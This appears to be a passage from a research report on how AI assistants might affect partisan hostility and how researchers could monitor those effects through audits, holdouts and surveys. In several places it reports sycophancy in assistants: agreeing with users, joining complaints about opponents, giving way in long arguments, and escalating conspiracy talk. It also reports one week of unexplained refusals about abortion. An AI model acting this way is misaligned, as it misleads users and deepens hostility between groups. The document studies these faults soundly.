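The 4.3 points and the 11 percent come from different studies. The 4.3 points is a before-and-after change, measured without a control group. The follow-up study had a control group, and its participants were 9.75 points warmer than that group straight after the chat and 1.03 points warmer a week later. If chats with these effects reached 40 percent of the population, average warmth would rise by 3.9 points at first and be 0.41 points higher after a week. But the follow-up study included only Democrats, and in the study of both parties, Republicans had warmed less than Democrats.

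The retention figure is also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the week-old effect ran from −0.41 to 2.47 points. Dividing those bounds by 9.75 puts retention between just below zero and 25 percent, so the 0.19 in the table could be as low as −0.07 or as high as 0.44. Comparing people's ranks instead of their average ratings gives retention of 21 percent, which would raise the 0.19 to 0.36.

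A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes everyone reached has the experimental conversation. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), the most common purposes include looking up candidates' positions and checking facts. Someone who asks where a Senate candidate stands on tariffs gets a few paragraphs about the candidate rather than ten minutes getting to know a simulated Republican. The figures in the table are therefore closer to what a deliberate national programme might achieve than to what assistants do now.

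### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of reach differ mainly because pollsters ask different questions. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,119 adults surveyed in February. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults surveyed in April, and caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers 1,892 registered voters surveyed in May.

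| What people report | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading AI summaries above search results | 60 percent | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Using chatbots at all | 49 percent | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, however rarely | Up to 44 percent | Verasight |
| Using chatbots every day | 24 percent | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15 percent | caucusai |
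| Using chatbots to get news | 13 percent | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8 percent | Van Green |

A figure around 40 percent is believable if it includes everyone who has ever asked an AI a political question, but it is far too high for regular use. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 2 percent of adults got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes, 16 percent rarely and 75 percent never.

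Search summaries reach more people than any other route, including people who don't want to use a chatbot. But a summary is a few sentences long and can't respond to what the reader thinks, so it probably affects each reader much less than a conversation would.

### Why repetition might add little

An assistant is available every day, so a single conversation may be the wrong thing to model. Suppose a user has one conversation a week. Each one adds e points of warmth, and a fraction r of the accumulated warmth survives until the next. Straight after the first conversation, the total is e. After the second it is e + re, after the third e + re + r²e, and so on. The total approaches a limit:

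peak = e ÷ (1 − r)

With e = 4.3 and r = 0.11, the peak is about 4.8 points, and the user almost reaches it after the second conversation. Just before each new conversation, her warmth has fallen to about half a point above where it started. If it fades at a constant percentage rate, her average over the week is about 1.9 points. If 40 percent of adults did this every week, the population would be 0.8 points warmer on average. When effects fade this fast, regular conversations mostly restore the warmth lost since the last one rather than adding to it.

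The formula assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, that the effects add together, that nobody reaches the top of the scale, and that the same fraction of the effect fades every week. The first assumption is probably too optimistic, since meeting a reasonable opponent is less surprising the tenth time. The last may be too pessimistic. Blattner and Rasocha paid Brazilians to talk to political opponents by video and followed them for three months. The effect on the feeling thermometer shrank a great deal at first and then stayed about the same.

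If the 11 percent that remains after a week were equally stable, each conversation would have a permanent effect of about half a point, and a year of them would total 24 points. That is implausible, if only because users would run out of false beliefs to correct. But the gap between 4.8 and 24 points shows how much the total depends on what happens after the first week.

### Benchmarks from treatments without assistants

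Four or five points is an ordinary result for a short treatment. Voelkel and colleagues chose 25 treatments from 252 submissions and tested them on 32,059 people. The treatments reduced partisan animosity by 5.0 points on average. The most effective was a video of pairs of British people bonding despite their political disagreements, which reduced it by 10.5 points. One of the 25 was a simple chatbot that asked people to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really were. It reduced animosity by 3.3 points, less than most of the others.

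Participants also had 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. The control group gave 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents.

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. They also ran experiments that gave people several treatments in one sitting or repeated the treatments. They concluded that such treatments are "not, on their own, a scalable solution" to conflict across a society, as quoted in Keskintürk (2025), *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*.

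A chatbot's immediate effect is therefore unremarkable, and any advantage it has must come from cost and convenience. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports that Holliday and colleagues consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool but hard to scale. An assistant can hold millions of conversations at once, but this solves the problem only if talking to software has the same effect as talking to a person, and the results for partisan bots after one week are not encouraging.

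### Which effects last

| Treatment | What the researchers measured | Time since treatment | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican bot (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 11 percent |
| Outparty bot that agreed with the user (Kim and colleagues) | Warmth towards the other party | A month or more | 12 percent |
| Treatments from the 25 that researchers retested (Voelkel and colleagues) | Partisan animosity | 2 weeks | 32 percent |
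| AI deep canvassing | Prejudice against immigrants and support for immigration | 5 weeks | 30 to 40 percent |

The third row probably makes short treatments look better than they generally are, because the ten treatments that Voelkel and colleagues retested included the seven strongest. Six of the ten still had a significant effect after two weeks.

The last row comes from *Deep canvassing using AI*. Deep canvassing is a long, emotionally engaging conversation that encourages someone to see another group's perspective, and campaigners usually do it in person. Here, 1,111 American adults talked to an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice against immigrants by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, 30 to 40 percent of these effects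 remained.

The canvassing AI's effect shrank by a much smaller share than the Republican bot's, but 30 to 40 percent of 0.13 is only 0.04 to 0.05, about the same as the Republican bot's 0.05 after a week. The Republican bot started with a much larger effect and lost most of it. An effect as small as the canvassing AI's is also hard to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size. The trial does suggest that an AI conversation can have a small effect for more than a month, though it measured feelings about immigrants rather than a rival party.

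### Who would have the conversations

Multiplying reach by an average effect works only if the people reached resemble the people in the experiment. The field experiment in Brazil suggests that they might not.

Blattner and Rasocha surveyed more than 5,000 people recruited through advertisements that didn't mention politics. They asked how much money each person would want for a 30-minute video call about politics with someone from the other side. The average was 45 reais ($8.40), about twice what people wanted for talking politics with someone from their own side. Sixty-three percent predicted that a call with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation. The most hostile people were the most pessimistic and the most eager to avoid the call.

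The researchers paid enough that many of these reluctant people took part. The calls narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two sides by 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect on hostility was more than twice as large among people who had been more hostile than the median. A programme that relies on volunteers would therefore tend to miss the people it could help most.

The average effect across a population depends on who uses the assistant. In an invented example, a conversation warms hostile people by 8 points and milder people by 2, and each group is half of the population. An experiment with equal numbers from each group finds an average effect of 5 points. If a service then reaches 20 percent of the population, multiplying 5 points by 20 percent gives an average change of 1 point across the population. But if the service reaches 36 percent of the milder group and only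 4 percent of the hostile group, the actual average change is 0.52 points.

Some evidence suggests that this problem would be smaller with bots, since people dreaded talking to a bot from the other party less than talking to a human opponent. In ordinary use, though, people aren't paid to talk to either.

According to caucusai, 21 percent of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. The figure was 17 percent among people planning to vote Republican in the congressional elections, 15 percent among those planning to vote Democratic, and 9 percent among the undecided. So interest was about equal between the two parties' voters and higher among people who had already picked a side. These breakdowns don't show whether the angriest partisans ask more often than the mildest.

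Partisans could also choose different assistants, as they choose different news channels. Burn-Murdoch's analysis relied on polling about which chatbots each party's supporters prefer, so some sorting has begun, but current usage limits how far it can have gone. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT and 24 percent use Gemini, compared with 8 percent for Grok and 6 percent for Claude. About 46 percent of the adults surveyed were Republicans or leaned Republican. Even if every Grok user were among them, only about 17 percent of Republicans (8 ÷ 46) would be using it. Most assistant users in either party must therefore use one that the other party's supporters also use. However, these totals would hardly reveal a minority who take all their political questions to a partisan assistant.

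### What the assistant replaces

The calculation so far also leaves out what people give up to make time for an assistant. In daily life, the effect is a difference:

net effect = effect of time with the assistant − effect of what the person would have done instead

The experiment on X gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Participants saw about 17 hostile posts a day, and seeing 15 fewer warmed them to the other party by 2.1 degrees. If an assistant replaced a fifth of someone's time on X, she would see three or four fewer hostile posts a day. Assuming the effect is proportional, she would warm by about half a degree without ever discussing politics with the assistant, and the change might last as long as the habit did. However, deactivation studies have had mixed results, so less time on a platform may not always help.

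In caucusai's poll, 62 percent of voters said they expected to learn about candidates through Google Search, 62 percent through discussions with friends, family or colleagues, and 53 percent through social media. An assistant that replaces a web search probably changes feelings very little. One that replaces a conversation with a colleague from the other party could make them worse, though many people have few such conversations. In Brazil, 40 percent of those surveyed had nobody from the other side among their five closest contacts.

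### Effects on people outside the trial

Warmth or hostility can also spread from users to the people around them. Suppose each user passes on a tenth of the effect to each of two other people, who do the same. The total effect is then 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original. To double the original effect, each person would have to pass on a total of half the effect they received.

Warmth could spread through real conversations. People who had talked to an outparty bot were six percentage points more likely than the control group to choose a conversation with a real opponent. If each extra conversation warmed people by 6 points, as political text chats between strangers did in Rossiter and Carlson's experiment, the average gain would be under 0.4 points per bot user, plus a similar gain for the human partners. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the participants had an opponent waiting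 and the alternative was to write about their own death.

Human partners might not need to be pleasant to reduce hostility. Blattner and Rasocha randomly matched people with opponents and found that hostility fell at least as much among those with a more hostile partner as among the rest. The researchers attribute this to pleasant surprise, since people had expected much worse.

Politicians and the media would react to a change in an assistant that half the country uses, though they have no reason to react to a trial with a thousand participants. A party that disliked the assistant's answers could call it biased. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of that kind made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. If it weakened effects on feelings as much, the 1.72 points in the first table would fall to about 1.24. Partisan publishers could also write more pages for assistants to draw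 on. Voelkel and colleagues expect competing messages to weaken their treatments outside a survey. *Barriers to Bridging Divides in the Real World*, a review of such research, notes that effects often shrink outside controlled settings.

Reactions could also work in the other direction. If voters became less hostile, politicians would gain less from contempt and might use it less. Voelkel and colleagues think that lasting change probably requires something that influences people repeatedly, such as feed algorithms, political rhetoric, journalism or education. An assistant that people consult every day could be another such influence. Holliday and colleagues also want changes in how political leaders behave and in the incentives that feed conflict. An experiment on individual users can't detect an effect that works through politicians, because everyone in both groups lives under the same ones.

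### The best case for a large fall

A large fall in hostility is most plausible if it doesn't depend on special conversations. Suppose the main AI companies had their assistants describe each party's voters accurately whenever the subject came up. Nobody would have to volunteer, so hostile users would get the same information as everyone else, and people could receive new small corrections before the effects of earlier ones faded. If half of all adults stayed 4 points warmer, the average would rise by 2 points, or 2.5 with the spillover above, which would offset about four years' growth in animosity.

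The effect would not come close to undoing the 21.9-point increase in affective polarization between 1978 and 2016. If assistants affected only their users, and 49 percent of adults use them, each user would have to become 45 points warmer toward the other party to reverse that increase. The 4-point figure is the weakest part of the argument, because it comes from bots that spoke as the other party's supporters, and no experiment has found that ordinary assistants make people warmer toward the other party.

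### The best case for a large rise

The argument for a large rise is that assistants already tend to agree with the person they are talking to. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day. On X, seeing about four extra hostile posts a day lowered people's warmth towards the other party by 2.5 points in a week. If an assistant that joined in complaints about the other party had a similar effect on daily users, average warmth across all adults would fall by about 0.6 points. The effect would have little time to fade, because the next day's conversation would renew it.

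The damage could also be concentrated in a small group. If 5 percent of adults became 20 points colder toward the other party, the population average would fall by only 1 point. They would probably be people who argue with an assistant at length, and they might choose the most agreeable one available. Many partisans already rate the other party at 0 on the thermometer, so their ratings can't fall further, but they could still become more certain that they are right or less willing to deal with opponents.

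The second case requires less change than the first because it extends an existing tendency, while the first relies on companies to introduce a new one. But most daily users rarely discuss politics, and the experiments on agreeable chatbots found more extreme opinions but did not measure hostility towards the other party. Given how people use assistants now, an average change of well under a point in either direction seems more likely than either case.

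## How the effects could be monitored

To find out whether assistants raise or lower affective polarization, researchers would need to track what the assistants write, how people use them, and how people's feelings change. Suppose an update makes an assistant twice as likely to join in when a user calls the other party's voters idiots. An audit of its answers could detect the change within days, but wouldn't show whether anyone has such conversations. Usage logs might show that 1 percent of users do, but not whether those users came away angrier or were already as angry as they could be. A national survey might find that ratings of the other party fell that month, but an election or a shooting could have caused the drop.

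### How often people talk politics

The companies hold the best usage data. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. In the United States, 5.75 percent of conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting. The share about elections or voting had grown about tenfold in a matter of weeks, so a monitor that sampled only quiet months would miss the peak.

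These are shares of conversations, not of people. The total would be about the same whether every user touched on politics in about one conversation in 20 or six users in a hundred talked about nothing else, but the two situations would be very different for polarization. The categories also don't capture tone, so a question about a government benefit and an hour-long complaint about Republicans each count as one political conversation.

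### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A language model grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of fault:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
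- amplifying the user's political stance ("user escalation")
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Of the five faults, user escalation is the closest to affective polarization, and it was among the three most common. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, particularly liberal ones. Two older models had bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that under 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

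That last figure is small partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in twenty is political, 0.01 percent of all responses is 0.2 percent of the political ones, which is still low. But ChatGPT handles billions of prompts a day, and 0.01 percent of a billion responses is 100,000. The test also leaves out web search, which is how partisan local news sites get into answers. GPT-5 is long out of date, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, cites the same test without giving newer scores.

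Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness with pairs of requests that take opposite sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and another against them. The test has 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A version of Claude checks whether the model helped equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for its predecessor. Most of the gain came from requests for persuasion and for humorous stories with a political point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 gave slightly more even-handed answers than Opus 5.

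Both companies use their own models to grade their own models, which is an obvious weakness. A less obvious one is that an assistant could score high for even-handedness while making Democrats and Republicans dislike each other more, if it helped each group insult the other equally well. OpenAI's escalation score is better suited to detecting this, but its published examples are single questions, and the assistants that Bisbee and colleagues tested gave way during long arguments.

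Outside testers using other criteria get much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have had another cause. Falling short on any one criterion was enough to fail, so the 90 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 98.3 percent. Neither figure measures contempt for voters.

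### Independent observatories

Independent researchers can also ask assistants the same questions repeatedly. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a team that queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 prompts, and collected over 16 million responses. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) evaluates the accuracy and sourcing of chatbots' answers about elections and the gaps between languages.

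In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that occasional audits aren't enough, because assistants change without notice and nobody can ask last month's version a new question. Their project, AI Watchman, asks language models about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion, then returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know why, but without a weekly record, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed the change.

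Monitoring is expensive because each prompt has to be repeated. Metaxa and Engler found that a prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats to give a reliable result. Testing six assistants on 500 prompts, with 20 repeats of each prompt, means collecting and grading 60,000 answers every week.

### Why the finished product can behave differently

Most audits save money by using an API instead of the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this choice affects results. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app, with memory switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

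The largest gap in 63 comparisons was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API than in the app. The test gives a model two versions of a personal conflict, with right and wrong reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the narrator both times. In some of the other comparisons, the app did better. Adding the apps' publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests reduced the average gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, a limitation shared by anyone who relies on an API.

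A model can also perform better in the app than through the API. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 percent of the time through the API and 94 percent in the app, where it had a system prompt. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies and delusions, with messages pasted in by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. The study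 had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance.

An observatory should therefore test the apps themselves. Some tests should run through real users' accounts, as in the Princeton audit, because fresh accounts have no history for the assistant to adapt to.

### What simulated partisans can show

Testing long political arguments with people is expensive, so researchers such as Bisbee and colleagues have a language model play the user. This works well for studying the assistant. The model can make the same complaint to six assistants a thousand times as a Republican, then again as a Democrat, and any difference in the replies comes from the assistant or from chance.

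Simulating people with a language model doesn't work for studying feelings. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini play pairs of Democrats and Republicans who talked to each other and rated both parties before and after. After political conversations, the simulated Democrats rated Republicans 6.0 degrees warmer on average, and the simulated Republicans rated Democrats 1.1 degrees warmer. These results look much like those from human experiments, but no one in the simulation felt anything, and Gemini may have been trained on reports of those experiments. Malvicini and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate a tool, not to replicate studies or offer insights.

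Simulated partisans also can't show how common such arguments are, because they never end the conversation as real users might when bored or when the assistant disagrees with them.

### Holding a change back from some users

The most reliable way for a company to measure the effect of a change is to withhold it from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout. For example, a company giving its assistant a longer memory could keep a random 5 percent of users on the old version for six months. It would then invite random samples of both groups to an ordinary-looking survey that includes feeling thermometers for both political parties, and compare respondents by assigned group, whether or not they ever discussed politics with the assistant.

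Because the new memory was assigned at random, a holdout measures the effect of that change on that product's users, in normal use and over a realistic period. It doesn't measure the effect of having an assistant at all, since both groups have one. Its main weakness is that only the company can run it, and a company might not publish a bad result. The 2020 collaboration between academics and Meta is a precedent for letting outsiders design such a study and report the results. Also, if the new version annoys some users so much that they leave or ignore the survey invitation, the people who answer in the two groups will no longer be alike.

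### Encouraging people to start or stop

Researchers who have no access to the product can randomize an offer instead:

1. They recruit people and record how warmly they feel towards both parties.
2. They offer a random half a payment to use an assistant for their political questions for two months, or to stop using one.
3. They record how many people in each half actually did so.
4. They measure everyone's feelings again, including those who ignored the offer.

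Dividing the difference in feelings by the difference in use gives the effect on the people whose behaviour the offer changed. If 60 percent of the encouraged group and 20 percent of the others used an assistant, the difference in use is 0.4. If the encouraged group also ended 0.4 points warmer than the others, the estimate is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 point.

This design can measure the effect of using an assistant compared with whatever people would otherwise have done, which a holdout can't. It assumes that the offer affects feelings only by changing use, so a payment that put people in a good mood would bias the result. Its main weakness is that it leaves out people whose use the offer doesn't change. A man who argues with Grok every night and won't stop for $50 contributes nothing to the estimate, although he may be the person most affected.

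### Linking surveys to donated chats

Researchers could ask the same panel of people to rate the parties every three months and to donate their chat histories, which services such as ChatGPT let users download. Software on each person's own computer would remove names before anything was sent. The researchers would then identify the political conversations, score how the assistant described each party's voters, and compare those scores with later changes in each person's ratings.

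Only a study that collects people's chats and surveys the same people can observe the assistant's answers, how people use it and how they feel about each party. Such a study could show how many people have long partisan arguments with an assistant and how hostile they were beforehand. But it can't establish whether the assistant caused any change in hostility. A woman who has just fallen out with her Republican brother may complain to an assistant more, receive more agreement and rate Republicans lower, all because of the quarrel. People willing to share their chats are also unlikely to be typical, and they may leave out embarrassing conversations.

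### Comparing before and after a model changes

When a company replaces its model, all its users get a new assistant at about the same time. Researchers who already survey people every week can compare the change in their feelings with the change among users of other assistants:

effect = change among the assistant's users − change among the comparison group

If the users' average rating of the outparty rises from 24 to 26 while the comparison group's rises from 25 to 26, the estimate is +1. This measures the effect of the new model only if the two groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers can check whether the ratings changed similarly in earlier weeks, and whether they still find an "effect" when they use false release dates. The second check exposed the problem with the Reddit study.

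The main weakness is that other things happen at the same time. If a release makes headlines for being "woke", the news coverage alone could change people's feelings. Unannounced updates, like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran into, also leave researchers unsure when the "before" period ended. Observatories could help by dating those updates.

### How many people a study needs

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly:

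n per group = 15.7 × SD² ÷ difference²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of the stated size at the usual 5 percent significance level. Those two choices determine the 15.7, which is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, assumed here to be 24 points. For a difference of 2 points, n is 15.7 × 576 ÷ 4, or about 2,260.

A study needs fewer people if they also give a rating beforehand, because the earlier ratings account for much of the variation in the later ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they account for 64 percent of it (0.8²), so the study needs only 36 percent as many people.

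| Difference to detect | One rating, afterwards | With an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,260 per group | 810 per group |
| 0.5 points | 36,000 per group | 13,000 per group |

A university can run a study with 810 people per group. But the average change across the population is likely to be well under a point, so the second row is more relevant, and few academic budgets could cover surveying 26,000 people twice (13,000 per group). A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a study that size. If 2 percent of the users it invited answered both surveys, it would have to invite 650,000 per group.

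Encouragement designs need more participants because many people ignore the offer. If the offer changes the behaviour of 40 percent of those who receive it, a 2-point effect on those people averages only 0.8 points across the whole group, and the study needs about 5,100 people per group instead of 810.

The same dilution applies to holdouts. If a change affects only the tenth of users who regularly discuss politics, and affects them by 2 points, the average effect across all users is 0.2 points. Detecting that would take about 81,000 people per group, even with earlier ratings. Surveying only people who regularly discussed politics before the random assignment brings the number back to 810. Researchers must not select people by what they did after the assignment, because the change itself may have affected who talks about politics.

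### Who could require or permit this

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the strongest existing basis for requiring such monitoring. Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to civic discourse and elections, and take steps to reduce them. Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks. The Commission's rules for such requests mention the results of tests on new features, which could include holdouts, where some users are not given the feature.

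OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation under the EU's Digital Services Act. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation could be limited to search, leaving out conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't consult the web. The Act separately gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but that helps little with studying private chats. Even full access would cover only risks in the EU, so it wouldn't entitle researchers to study American partisans. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the largest models to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, a duty that Metaxa and Engler think could extend to politically relevant answers.

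The United States government has focused on what models say. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only truth-seeking and ideologically neutral language models. It doesn't cover the assistants the public uses or require anyone to measure effects on users. Metaxa and Engler call the order misguided and harmful. They cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, so neutrality and accuracy may conflict. They also cite a review that found states had proposed laws on election misinformation from chatbots but had enacted none.

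American researchers who test the apps may find that companies' terms of service forbid automated use. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect such work from lawsuits, since some social media companies have sued researchers.

Consent is harder for chats than for most data. EU law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and a chat history may also reveal illnesses, debts and the private affairs of relatives who never agreed to take part. The Princeton researchers let participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it. For a holdout, the survey can ask respondents for permission to link their answers to their assigned group and to a few counts, such as the number of political conversations, so nobody outside the company has to read a chat.

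### A minimal set of indicators

Four indicators would cover answers, use and feelings at a tolerable cost.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that endorse or add to insults about either party's voters | Weekly, in the apps, with matching prompts for both parties and some 20-turn arguments | A significant rise for either party that a repeat test confirms |
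| Accuracy about who each party's voters are and what they want | Monthly, against good survey figures | Errors that regularly make either side look more extreme than it is |
| Share of users who have long partisan arguments with the assistant | Monthly, counted by company as people, not conversations | A doubling within a year, which should trigger a survey of those users |
| Warmth towards the outparty and the inparty, reported separately | Twice a year, in a holdout or a randomized panel | A significant fall in outparty warmth, in a study large enough to detect 0.5 points among all users or 2 points among those who discuss politics |

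The repeat test in the first row is meant to prevent false alarms. A weekly check at the 5 percent level would produce two or three false alarms a year by chance, but two in a row should happen only about once in eight years. A company should correct a confirmed rise without waiting for evidence about users' feelings, because an assistant has no good reason to express unprompted contempt for millions of voters.

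The choice of 0.5 points in the last row is a judgment. Partisan animosity grew by about that much every ten months, on average, between 1978 and 2016, and a change that size would matter if one product update caused it. A study with 13,000 people per group would measure the effect to within about 0.35 points either way, so a result near zero would be reassuring. With only 500 people per group, the estimate would be too imprecise for that.

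Opinion measures such as *DeliberationBench*, which is also offered as a monitoring tool, could run alongside these indicators but can't replace the feeling thermometer. A fall in the national average alone shouldn't prompt action against an assistant, because too many other things affect it. If a holdout shows a fall, someone should read the assistant's answers before the company changes anything. Users may have cooled towards a party because the assistant accurately told them what its leaders had done, and a company that suppressed such answers to improve a thermometer score would be misleading its users.
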